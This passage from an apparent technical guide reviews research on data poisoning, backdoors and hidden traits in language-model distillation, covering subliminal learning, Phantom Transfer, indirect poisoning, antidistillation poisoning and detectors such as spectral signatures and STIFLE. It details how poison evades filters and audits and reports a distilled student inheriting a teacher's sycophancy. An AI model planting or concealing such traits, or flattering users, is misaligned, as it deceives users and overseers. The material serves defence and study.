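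Broader properties and hidden traits can pass from teacher to student through text. In the same study, teachers that had trained on the questions of a science test raised their students' average score from 26.3% to 31.1%, whether the students learned from text or from probabilities.

### A procedure for the firm

The firm should prefer a model released by its original developer to a copy modified by someone unknown, because the attack De Muri and colleagues describe requires the attacker to publish a teacher. It should then test the teacher on a few hundred of its own prompts and read the replies. One of the six older teachers gave harmful answers 12.7% of the time without its trigger, which a careful reader would notice. Standard ability tests are less useful, because the teachers with common-word triggers lost only two or three points on a broad knowledge test. However, those trained to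 give harmful answers also lost about nine points on a test of truthfulness.

If the firm uses a modified copy, it can compare the copy's probabilities with the original model's on the same prompts. A refusal or product name that becomes a little more likely whenever certain common words appear would deserve investigation. Nobody has tested this check against common-word triggers. It would also produce false alarms, because benign fine-tuning shifts probabilities too.

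The prompts should be ones the teacher's publisher couldn't have anticipated. Private questions written after the teacher's release are better than a well-known public list. But anyone could guess that a support firm's prompts will contain "order" and "delivery", so privacy reduces the risk without removing it. Customers' own questions are less predictable, but they let an attacker put a rare trigger into the prompts. At 5 questions per account, 30 accounts could supply the 150 triggered prompts that were enough to pass on the backdoor in the experiment. With a cap of 1 question, the 50 accounts in the firm's threat model could supply only 50 triggered prompts, fewer than the 60 that failed. However, Sumit and colleagues tested these smaller numbers on only one family.

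If the teacher comes from a stranger, training the student on the teacher's text is safer than also using its probabilities. The firm may lose some quality this way. It can measure the loss by training two small students, one on text alone and one on text and probabilities, and comparing their support answers. Keeping only the probabilities of the teacher's most likely tokens may not stop a backdoor from transferring. Mansurov and colleagues kept only the top 1,000 tokens at each position, and the backdoor still transferred. The case for using probabilities is much stronger if the firm itself trained the teacher on data it trusts.

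Finally, the firm should test teacher and student on the same inputs, with control strings and with the suspected trigger in more than one position. A judge model should score the replies so that paraphrases count. Suppose the student refuses 40% of the time after a suspicious phrase. If it also refuses 38% of the time after the controls, its selectivity is 0.02, and the student probably refuses too readily. If it refuses only 3% of the time after the controls, its selectivity is 0.37, and the firm should treat the phrase as a trigger.

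To help locate the source of the behaviour, the firm can train a second student without the teacher, keeping the suspicious records unchanged and replacing the teacher's other answers with ones written by staff. If the second student shows the behaviour, the suspicious records are enough to cause it. If it doesn't, the records may still be poisoned, as the Qwen students showed. Testing the teacher and both students takes 23,040 replies, at 7,680 per model.

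All this requires a suspected trigger, which the firm usually won't have. It can still measure how easily its own distillation process passes on backdoors. An engineer gives a copy of the teacher a harmless backdoor, such as ending its answer with a particular greeting, distils the copy in the usual way and measures the student's selectivity. The firm can learn from the result whether switching from probabilities to text would help, but not whether the real teacher contains a backdoor.

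### Owners who poison their own outputs

A teacher's owner may also want the student to fail. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models. An owner can respond by altering the teacher's answers so that they make poor training data, which is data poisoning used as a defense. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) aims to reduce the student's accuracy by more than a chosen margin $\delta$ while reducing the teacher's by no more than a small margin $\epsilon$.

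The best-known method comes from Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*. It targets written-out reasoning, which is especially useful for training. The owner doesn't know what the student will be, so a small model, the *proxy*, stands in for it. For each possible next token, the method estimates how much training on that token would increase the proxy's loss on a chosen task. If that estimate is $\Delta_i$ and the teacher's usual probability is $q_i$, the method picks token $i$ with a probability proportional to

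$$q_i^{1/\tau}\, e^{\lambda \Delta_i}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the poison. With $\lambda = 0$ the teacher answers normally. The owner makes a second copy of the proxy and moves its weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at the task, because a separate training step for every candidate token would take far too long. Tokens that are more likely in the worse copy than in the original get a higher $\Delta_i$.

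On maths problems, the teacher could still answer 70% correctly while students trained on its reasoning did worse than they had before. Raising the temperature alone harmed students as much only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. The defence still makes answers less accurate for honest customers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) puts the drop in accuracy at roughly 20% for the teacher and 40% for the student.

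Libon and colleagues also found that the poison is easy to undo. The altered reasoning often contained repeated passages, and deleting them made the data useful again at every poisoning strength that left the teacher at least 70% accurate. At the three weakest settings they tested, asking twice as many questions and retrying the wrong answers restored nearly all of the student's accuracy. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) collected no extra answers but gave more weight to the examples that helped the student most, which raised its accuracy by roughly 50% relative to a student that weighted all examples equally. They also propose a faster defence, which takes 1.6 times the normal generation time instead of 2.9, but conclude that strong distillation remains hard to stop.

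Newer methods have similar problems. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes a defence that changes the style of the teacher's reasoning, for example by adding digressions, but only for users whom a detector has flagged. This lowered students' accuracy on maths by about 6% to 12%. Simple paraphrasing didn't remove the effect, but rewriting by a capable language model did. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a competitor will probably train the student further with reinforcement learning, and that some defences which look effective after distillation fail at that stage.

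These defences are harder to make work than a backdoor, because they are meant to cause general damage, which seems to depend on the share of poisoned data, and the altered answers must remain useful to a reader. Ngo and Chattopadhyay found a clear effect only when they altered at least 75% of the responses. When they altered 50% or less, students did about as well as those trained on unaltered answers. The defence therefore achieves very little if the detector misses half of a competitor's accounts.

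It is hard to tell how much of this companies use. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was developing ways to make outputs less useful for unauthorised distillation. According to leaked source code cited by Libon and colleagues, Anthropic's interface secretly added invented tool definitions to some sessions. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. That figure measures the amount of data collected, not the quality of the student models trained on it.

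Other model owners withhold information instead of corrupting it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract reasoning that the company keeps from users. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (September 2026) reports that Chinese AI companies run elaborate quality tests to detect countermeasures, such as poisoned answers, in the data they collect.

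A detector could flag an honest firm by mistake, because detectors look for many similar questions in a short time, and 15,000 support questions sent over a weekend would fit that description. Ngo and Chattopadhyay didn't measure what happens to wrongly flagged customers. Their altered answers are mostly correct, but *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) cites an earlier method that returned wrong answers to unusual queries. Before it starts, the firm should check that the provider's terms allow distillation and tell the provider what it plans to do. It should also ask the same few dozen questions at the beginning, middle and end of the run. If the later answers are noticeably longer, stranger or less accurate, it should stop and ask the provider why before training on them.

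## Hidden traits that survive content filtering

A student model can acquire its teacher's preference from records that never mention it. Researchers have shown this with lists of numbers, computer code and short everyday answers. Checking the firm's synthetic answers for false claims, odd phrases or a product that comes up too often therefore doesn't help against a hidden trait.

### Preferences passed on through numbers

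Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in July 2025, called it *subliminal learning*, and published the work in *Nature* in April 2026. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, using a *system prompt* (standing instructions that come before a conversation), and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest without the system prompt. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Code and written-out maths also passed on traits. Teachers trained to behave harmfully on many subjects passed on that behaviour through numbers too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

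Hadley and Gultepe (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* and kept only replies made up entirely of whole numbers below 1,000, which left no words for a keyword filter to match. They also note that Cloud and colleagues had other models search the original data for the trait, without success.

The effect is uneven, though. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and none for a whole statement such as "AI is superior to humans". In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) had teacher models summarise news stories. The summaries almost always passed on a love of whales but never a love of giraffes.

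Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, help to explain why it is so hard to filter these records one at a time. For a list of numbers $r$, they define a *preference gap*,

$$G(r) = \log P(r \mid \text{biased prompt}) - \log P(r \mid \text{neutral prompt}),$$

where the second term is an average over several neutral prompts. Averaged over everything the biased teacher writes, the gap can't be negative, but a single list can have a gap of either sign. The gap was a poor guide to what one training step on one list would do, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. The researchers then sorted the lists into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's gap and its student's movement towards the trait was between 0.77 and 0.85. Each record carries a signal too weak to notice, and training adds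 the signals up.

### Why the base model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a teacher and a student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, moves the student towards the teacher or, at worst, at right angles to that direction.

The reasoning is short. Suppose the student has weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher has $\theta_0 + d$, where $d$ is small. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $Jd$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step is proportional to $J^\top J d$. The overlap between that step and $d$ is

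$$d^\top J^\top J d = \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

If the teacher acquired its preference for owls through a weight change along $d$, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in the same direction. This effect depends on the two models starting from the same weights.

A toy experiment shows that a trait can pass from teacher to student through data unrelated to it. The teacher is a small network that learns to recognise handwritten digits and has a few extra outputs with no meaning. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and learns only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It then recognises digits well above chance, although it has never trained on an image of one.

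Madl (2026) points out in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* that the theorem establishes whether transfer can happen but not how strong it will be. The theorem also fits the owl experiment only loosely, since a system prompt leaves the teacher's weights unchanged. Hadley and Gultepe tested more directly whether incidental features of the weights carry the signal. The signal could instead come from ordinary associations. For example, a cat-loving model might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. If such associations were responsible, adding random noise to the weights of both models should weaken the transfer. Instead, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in the other.

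This would explain why number lists rarely pass traits between different models. Training a Qwen model on lists from GPT-4o had almost no effect, and Liu and colleagues also found much weaker transfer across models. The invented firm's larger teacher and its small assistant can't have started from the same weights, so this form of the effect is probably a minor risk for its first dataset. The risk grows if the firm later uses the assistant to write training data for the assistant's successor.

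Other experiments have found related routes.

- The student may acquire a neighbouring trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that a student sometimes moved further towards a related colour than towards the teacher's own. A test for the exact trait could therefore miss the transfer.
- The student may never see the teacher's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a biased judge model only scored the student's outputs, and some traits still passed through the scores. Others didn't, and a trait could transfer to one student but not another.
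- There may be no teacher at all. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models on uniformly random numbers and chose which ones to leave out of the loss. The choice changed the model's favourite animal. The numbers that worked best differed between models and even between repeat runs, but the result suggests that whoever controls a filter could also plant a trait.

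### Faithful paraphrases

Few firms train on random numbers, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences in March 2026. They used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student. They gave the teacher a system prompt describing its love for a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the researchers discarded those that scored 0.95 or less out of 1. They trained each student on 10,000 paraphrases and compared it with a student whose teacher had no system prompt.

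The preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points and the preference for eagles by 11.1. Elephants and wolves gained between 2 and 3 points, and the rise for owls was too small to distinguish from chance.

The researchers then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase sentences that insulted dolphins. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. The same insults paraphrased by a neutral teacher made no significant difference, so frequent mentions of dolphins don't explain the rise. A check for softened insults found only 7 cases, or 0.3% of the accepted sample. The researchers read the paraphrases that a second judge model had flagged, but didn't have people judge how faithful the paraphrases were overall. The tests covered only one model and a handful of animals.

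A reviewer who compared each paraphrase with its original would approve nearly all of this data. The firm should therefore not assume that a biased model is safe for mechanical jobs such as rewording help pages. Hadley and Gultepe mention earlier work in which paraphrasing destroyed the signal, but in that work the teacher had already generated the data before it was paraphrased. In the dolphin experiment, the paraphrasing introduced the signal.

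### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov et al., February 2026, later revised) turned subliminal learning into a practical attack. The researchers gave a teacher model everyday prompts from the Alpaca dataset and a system prompt telling it to love one of four subjects: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They also told it to answer in as few words as possible, which left little room for open praise. They then deleted every record that matched any of about 100 patterns linked to the subject. Another model rated each remaining record three times, and the researchers removed any record that received a rating above zero.

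The surviving data looks like training in giving short answers. When asked what an API is, the UK-loving teacher answered "A software intermediary." The teacher was Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. The next table shows how often each student named the subject when asked 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, president, leader or country.

| Subject | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemma 3 | OLMo 2 |
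|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 80% | 66% | 62% | 42% |
| Reagan | 84% | 76% | 92% | 74% |
| Stalin | 16% | 65% | 18% | 2% |
| United Kingdom | 44% | 46% | 34% | 10% |

Students trained on clean short answers almost never named these subjects. The average in the table is 51%, compared with 37% when GPT-4.1 was the teacher. GPT-4.1 produced no effective pro-Stalin data, perhaps because it wouldn't adopt the persona. Draganov and colleagues later added three more students, whose results varied widely. Qwen3 named Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12%, while Gemma 4 named them 6% and 38% of the time.

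The attack works only for some targets. In a test with 30 public figures, the largest student model's preference rose by at least ten points for 11 of them, and the smallest student model's for 6. Marie Curie and Nelson Mandela worked well as targets on every model size, while Picasso did not work well on any. Nobody has tested commercial products, the targets the firm's competitor would care about.

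Unlike the number lists, this data works across model families. Draganov and colleagues suggest that all language models learn similar links between wording and subject, so a different model can pick up the same faint hints. Some hints in the pro-UK data are visible with hindsight, such as "bin liners" in a list of party supplies and a message of condolence that begins "Oh, love". Gisler and colleagues also criticise an earlier version because associations with the subject survived the filtering. Phantom Transfer may therefore be partly an ordinary bias spread across the data, too faint to detect in any single record.

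### Eleven attempts to clean the data

Draganov and colleagues count 11 defences, although one is a control that deletes a random 10% of the records. They tested six of the 11 on all four students and all four subjects. Some defenders in the tests had far more information than a real defender would.

| Defence | What the defender knew | Average success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Random deletion of 10% | Nothing | 55.7% |
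| Unusual word frequencies | Ordinary Alpaca answers | 51.6% |
| Unusual word frequencies | A clean version of the same dataset | 52.8% |
| Model as judge | Nothing about the attack | 53.3% |
| Model as judge | The method, the subject and examples | 47.7% |
| Another model paraphrases every answer | Nothing | 35.9% |

The word filters and judges flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned records, about the same rate as for clean ones. Weak filters alone don't explain this, because judge models given a full description of the attack removed every poisoned record from four other published attacks, with almost no false alarms.

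Paraphrasing helped most, but its effects were unpredictable. For GPT-4.1 Mini, it reduced mentions of Reagan from 78% under random deletion to 24%, but mentions of the UK rose from 36% to 52%.

The researchers tried the other five defences on GPT-4.1 Mini only. Four look for unusual groups or directions in the records' embeddings, and the attack still succeeded against them 30% to 82% of the time. The fifth was a classifier trained on real examples of all four poisons, which no ordinary defender would have. It sorted records into five classes and was right 40% of the time, against 20% for guessing. It stopped the Stalin attack completely, but the other attacks still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time.

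Most of these datasets were 100% poisoned, which helps explain why filters failed. If every record carries a little of the signal, the records that remain after deleting the most suspicious 6% still carry it.

### How close this comes to a real pipeline

A dataset could realistically be entirely poisoned if one untrusted model writes all of it. That could be true of the firm's 15,000 synthetic answers, but they make up only 30% of its training set. This attack depends on the poisoned share of each training run rather than the number of poisoned records, so mixing all the data into one run should weaken it if the other 35,000 records are clean. A diluted attack can still work, since a version with a trigger succeeded when half the records were clean.

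The kind of question also matters. With 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, the student named the subject more than half the time, compared with less than 20% of the time for the same number of answers to moderately open prompts. Support questions usually have only a few reasonable answers, so they probably give the teacher less room to express a preference. Product recommendations are an exception, which the firm might reserve for its own staff.

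One of two side effects that would make the published attack easier to notice is that the student models' replies become very short. After training, their replies to a set of test questions averaged about 30 characters, compared with several hundred before. A support assistant that gave such short answers would be useless, and nobody has shown that the attack works as well with answers of normal length.

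The poison also seems to have damaged the students' general knowledge when Gemma 3 was the teacher. On a standard test, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after training on clean short answers and between 23% and 36% after training on poisoned ones. With GPT-4.1 as the teacher, the drop was smaller, from 70% to between 56% and 63%. A firm that had trained a second student on clean data for comparison would probably have noticed the larger drop, but most firms don't have one.

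In the main test, the model was asked for its favourites in five words or fewer, so the results don't show how the preference would affect advice to a customer. A milder preference could still matter commercially, because an assistant that slightly favours one brand can do so in thousands of conversations.

### Questioning the trained student

Draganov and colleagues had more success when they examined the trained model instead of its data. They asked each pro-Reagan student four direct questions, such as what its favourite thing was and where its loyalty lay, and had a judge model decide whether something was wrong. The judge flagged all four students every time, and an unpoisoned Gemma 3 30% of the time. All four students were compared with that same Gemma 3, so differences between the models may account for part of the gap.

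Detecting that a model has a problem is easier than identifying the problem. The judge's explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of cases for one student, 30% for another, and never for the other two. Petri, an automated tool in which one model interviews the model being tested and another reads the transcript, did worse. It rated the poisoned students between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10 for needing attention, and the clean model 6.4.

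A trigger made the trait much harder to find. The researchers trained students to favour Catholicism only when a prompt hinted at Reagan. When questioned directly, three of the four students looked suspicious in at most 20% of cases, compared with 10% for the clean model. The fourth, Gemma 3, still looked suspicious in 80% of cases. No explanation mentioned Reagan or Catholicism.

### Behaviour that never appears in the data

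In the attacks described so far, a biased model writes the training data and passes on its trait through that data. *Winter Soldier* (ICLR 2026) describes a more deliberate approach called *indirect poisoning*. The attacker chooses a secret prompt and response, then searches for other text that will train the model to answer the prompt with that response. Neither the prompt nor the response appears in the training data.

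The search works with gradients, the directions in which training would move the weights. Let $g_s$ be the gradient from training on the secret pair and $g(x)$ the gradient from training on some other text $x$. The attacker adjusts $x$ to maximise

$$\cos\big(g_s, g(x)\big),$$

the cosine of the angle between them. When the two point the same way, training on $x$ changes the model much as training on the secret would.

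The researchers trained models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, with less than 0.005% of the text poisoned. For the largest model, they used four secrets and checked whether the correct response tokens were among its most likely predictions. The chance of a model matching this well without training on the poison was less than 1 in $10^{55}$. Scores on standard tests barely changed. Putting the secrets directly into the data worked even better, but a search of the data could then find them.

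*Winter Soldier* presents the method mainly as a way for a dataset's owner to prove that someone trained on it. An attacker would have to know the model's architecture and how it splits text into tokens, and would need enough computing power to train a similar model. The poison is also gibberish, which a quality filter can catch. In this form the method poses little threat to the firm, but it shows that searching a dataset for a forbidden phrase can't prove that a model trained on it hasn't learned the phrase.

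### STIFLE: finding a trait nobody has named

Most defences against hidden traits require the defender to know which trait to look for. Liu and colleagues, for example, measure the direction in which a known trait moves the student and penalise movement along it during training. In one test this reduced malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%. Egan and colleagues object that a firm that already knew the trait could test for it, and that unknown traits are the real danger.

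Their method, STIFLE (October 2026), looks for whatever a teacher passes on regardless of the task. One teacher writes $m$ datasets on different tasks. Engineers fine-tune the same base model separately on each, and record the change in its weights as an update $\Delta_j$. They then compute the mean update and a *scatter matrix*, which describes how the updates vary around that mean:

$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \Delta_j, \qquad S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j (\Delta_j - \bar\Delta)(\Delta_j - \bar\Delta)^\top.$$

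The estimated direction of the trait is the inverse scatter matrix times the mean update, scaled to length 1:

$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta \rVert}.$$

Suppose there are four datasets and only two directions matter, the trait and a useful capability.

| Dataset (invented example) | Trait | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 8 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 8 |
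| Mean | 1 | 5 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 9 |
| Mean divided by variance | 100 | 0.56 |

The mean update, (1, 5), points mostly at the capability. The covariance between the two columns is zero, so multiplying by $S^{-1}$ divides each mean by its variance. The result, (100, 0.56), is almost purely the trait. The capability has the larger mean, but it varies much more across the datasets, so dividing by its variance nearly removes it from the estimate.

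The method depends on three assumptions. The trait must appear in every update with the same sign, and more consistently than any capability. Its strength must not rise or fall with the capabilities, as it would if the tasks needed the trait. The datasets must also differ enough for their peculiarities to cancel out.

The last two columns of the table show how the estimate can go wrong when a firm's tasks are all alike. If the capability components were 4.9, 4.9, 5.1 and 5.1, their variance would also be 0.01, and the estimate would be (100, 500), which is mostly capability. Four datasets about refunds, deliveries, returns and invoices might well have components this similar. The firm would do better to have the teacher also write code, summaries and stories, even if it never uses them in its product.

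Egan and colleagues tested STIFLE on Qwen2.5-7B with ten tasks, including lists of minerals, maths problems and news summaries. The traits were all preferences for animals. For each task they measured, they estimated the trait's direction from the other nine tasks and subtracted it from the task's own update. In every case they could remove the preference without harming the student's performance on the task.

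The direction can also show what the trait is. When the researchers subtracted five to eight times as much, the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. Performance on the original task had collapsed by then, so this is useful only for diagnosis. STIFLE always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so someone has to inspect what that direction does.

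The researchers used one base model, small add-on weights, and the same system prompt for every task, which makes a consistent trait more likely. They argue that a trait that transfers unevenly is less worrying because the student won't show it reliably. That argument is reasonable for a general disposition, but not for a backdoor or a competitor's bias that appears only when customers ask about one product. Egan and colleagues leave such conditional traits to future work.

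*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (November 2026) uses a method that needs less preparation. It compares a single student model's update with directions for particular words in the base model to look for hidden traits, and it doesn't need the training data.

### Which hidden channels an audit can reach

In a June 2026 study, Madl explains why a check that works in one experiment may fail in another. Hidden traits can travel through different parts of a model, and each part needs a different audit.

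In the toy digit-reading network, the trait passes from teacher to student through the internal weights. A check before training computes the student's first update and measures the angle between that update and the direction in which the teacher's weights moved when it learned the trait. The smaller the angle, the more of the trait the student later acquired, with a rank correlation of about 0.95.

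The same check is unreliable for names in real language models. Madl removed a company's name from the loss so that the student never trained on it directly, but the student still gave the name an average probability of 0.40. A language model scores each possible next token using a row of numbers stored for that token, and similar tokens have similar rows. The teacher raises the probabilities of tokens similar to the name, and when the student learns to copy those probabilities, its probability for the name rises too. This happens even if the teacher and student don't share starting weights, so deleting a brand's name may not remove the brand when a firm distils from token probabilities.

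Madl's free tool, distill-lint, finds traces of this channel by comparing the student with its base model and listing tokens whose probability has risen unusually far. It can then edit the name's row to stop it overlapping with its neighbours. In one model, this edit removed the leak without harming what the student was meant to learn.

| What transfers | Where it travels | Check before training | Check after training |
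|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recognition in a toy network | Internal weights | Works well | Test the ability directly |
| Preference for a name | Rows that score the tokens | Unreliable | Look for names with raised probability |
| Agreeing with false claims | Mostly internal weights | Weak | None of the audits tried worked |

The last row shows the most serious case for an assistant. Madl distilled a sycophantic teacher but excluded from the loss the words that mark agreement and correction. The student still acquired about 63% of the teacher's tendency, and four audits in two model families failed to detect it. A clean result from distill-lint would therefore be no evidence that a student is free of sycophancy.

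For such habits, Madl recommends control over the teacher and the distillation process. Gisler and colleagues similarly suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated it. Testing may be easier than it sounds, because the teachers' traits in these experiments were not concealed. A direct question would have revealed the owl-loving model's preference. Before generating its 15,000 answers, the firm could ask its teacher for favourite brands, compare its advice on rival products, and check whether it agrees with customers who are wrong. It should use the same service and settings for the test as for the data, so that any system prompt added by the provider affects both. These checks could still miss a preference that depends on a trigger.

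## Screening records before training

Once the invented firm has collected all 50,000 records, it can run general detectors over them. A *detector* scores each record and flags those whose scores pass a threshold. It can work only if poison differs from clean data in a way that it measures.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no detector can avoid such an assumption. They pasted hats onto some cat photographs in ImageNet without changing the labels. The trained classifier was then more likely to predict "cat" whenever a hat appeared, yet a cat in a hat is a plausible photograph. A tennis ball worked as a trigger even in the unaltered dataset. Reese and colleagues also found that models pick up exploitable shortcuts from ordinary data, which makes it harder to tell a flaw from an attack.

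The table lists the main detectors in the order a pipeline would run them, starting with the cheapest.

| Detector | What it assumes about poison | Cost for 50,000 records | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and duplicate checks | It is malformed or copied | Minutes | Varied wording |
| Word frequencies | It overuses certain words | Minutes | Common words, or a trigger based on style |
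| Perplexity | It reads unnaturally | One pass through a small language model | Fluent writing |
| Clustering of features | It forms its own group inside a model | Training a model, then one pass | Poison that the model represents like clean data |
| Spectral signatures | It shifts a model's features strongly in one direction | The same, plus a short calculation | Weak or varied shifts |
| Review by a language model | It looks wrong to a careful reader | Under $500, at less than a cent per record | Correct, harmless-looking records |
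| Influence estimates | Each record changes the model unusually strongly | Training a model, then a gradient for every record | Many records with small effects |

### Checks on the text

A format check rejects records with missing fields, invisible characters or extreme lengths. A duplicate check finds exact copies by their hashes and near-copies by their embeddings. Both checks miss poison that has been rewritten. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* tested a case in which an attacker poisons a benchmark's test questions. The developer has a model write new training examples from those questions, then removes any too similar to the originals. The backdoor still worked at least 90% of the time.

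A word-frequency check compares new data with a trusted set, such as answers written by the firm's own staff. If a word appears in 240 of 10,000 hub records and 12 of 10,000 trusted ones, it is 20 times as common in the hub records, and someone should find out why. Many of these words will have a harmless explanation, such as being the name of a new product.

In labelled data, a detector can measure a word's effect instead of its frequency. *SCOUT* (2025) trains a temporary classifier on part of the data, calculates how strongly each word pushes it towards a particular label, and removes the examples containing suspicious words. This makes a fine-tuning run take 19% to 32% longer. Such statistics work only on words that recur, so they may miss a trigger that varies from record to record.

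*Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) describes two kinds of perplexity filter. One ranks whole records and removes those with the highest perplexity. The other deletes a suspect word and checks whether the perplexity drops sharply, as it would if the word didn't belong.

Perplexity filters have performed poorly in recent evaluations. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), biased answers had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for harmless ones, so a filter would tend to remove the harmless ones first. The BenchDoor records also had lower perplexity than clean data, and filters that flagged high perplexity caught at most 2.8% of them. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) tested perplexity filtering on 100 poisoned and 100 clean examples of written-out reasoning. A threshold that caught 15% of the poisoned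 examples also removed 18% of the clean ones, which is worse than deleting at random.

This is probably because attackers now use language models to write their poison, and other language models can easily predict that text. The firm could instead flag records with unusually low perplexity, but it would then flag many of its own synthetic answers.

### Checks on a model's features

A model converts each record into a *feature vector*, a list of numbers it uses to produce its output. Several detectors train a model on the suspect data and examine these vectors. The model may learn to label clean records by their content and poisoned ones by the trigger alone, in which case their vectors form separate groups. *Activation clustering* uses the vectors to split the records with each label into two groups, then checks whether one group looks like a separate population.

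In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) look for a single direction that separates poisoned records from clean ones. For $n$ records with the same label and feature vectors $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the calculation has three steps.

1. Subtract the average vector from each record's vector: $c_i = r_i - \bar r$.
2. Find the direction $v$, of length 1, in which the centred vectors vary most. This is the $v$ that maximises $\sum_i (c_i \cdot v)^2$.
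3. Score each record by its squared projection onto that direction: $\tau_i = (c_i \cdot v)^2$.

The defender removes the highest-scoring records, 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned ones, and retrains from scratch. Here is an example with five records and two features.

| Record (invented example) | Features | Centred | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 1) | (−2, −1) | 4 |
| Clean | (1, 3) | (−2, 1) | 4 |
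| Clean | (3, 1) | (0, −1) | 0 |
| Clean | (3, 3) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Poisoned | (7, 2) | (4, 0) | 16 |

The average is (3, 2). After centring, the squares sum to 24 for the first feature and 4 for the second, and the products of the two features sum to zero. The direction of greatest variance is therefore (1, 0), and the poisoned record has by far the highest score.

On CIFAR-10, adding 250 poisoned images to the 5,000 clean ones under one label was enough to create a backdoor that worked about 90% of the time. Tran and colleagues' screening method often removed every poisoned image, and retraining brought the model's error rate on triggered images to within 1% of a clean model's. The method failed when applied to raw pixels, so it depends on features a model has learned.

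They also prove a condition under which the method works. If the poisoned share is $\varepsilon$ and neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, it is enough that the two groups' averages $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ satisfy

$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart if 5% of the records are poisoned, and about 35 apart if only 0.5% are. The firm should therefore run the calculation on each source separately, since 250 poisoned records are 5% of the labelled messages but only 0.5% of the whole dataset. Chat records have no class labels, so the firm would have to group them by source or subject.

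The method can also pick the wrong direction. If the clean records' second feature took the values −3 and 7 instead of 1 and 3, the direction of greatest variance would be (0, 1). Every clean record would then score 25, and the poisoned one 0.

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by first estimating the average and spread of the clean records with robust statistics, which a few extreme records can't distort much. It then rescales the data so that the clean records vary equally in every direction, a step called *whitening*. In the example, this moves the clean records to (±1, ±1) and the poisoned one to (5, 0), where it stands out again. Ordinary estimates from all five records wouldn't help, because the rescaled data would vary equally in every direction with the poisoned record included. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training*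 (2022) proves that filtering can fail in this way without robust estimates.

These detectors have had mixed results against subtler attacks. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures against a clean-label attack with 100 poisoned images among 800. The researchers specified which class to search and had the detector flag 135 images, but for most pairs of classes it flagged none of the poisoned ones. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) reports that SPECTRE detected the paper's attack on some datasets but not others.

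Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, designed an attack to keep poisoned images from separating from clean ones. Some of the images with the trigger kept their correct labels, so the model had to combine the trigger with the rest of the picture. The triggers in the training data were also weaker and more varied than the one used later to activate the backdoor. The poisoned images no longer formed a separate cluster, and the backdoor still worked.

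### Review by a language model and influence estimates

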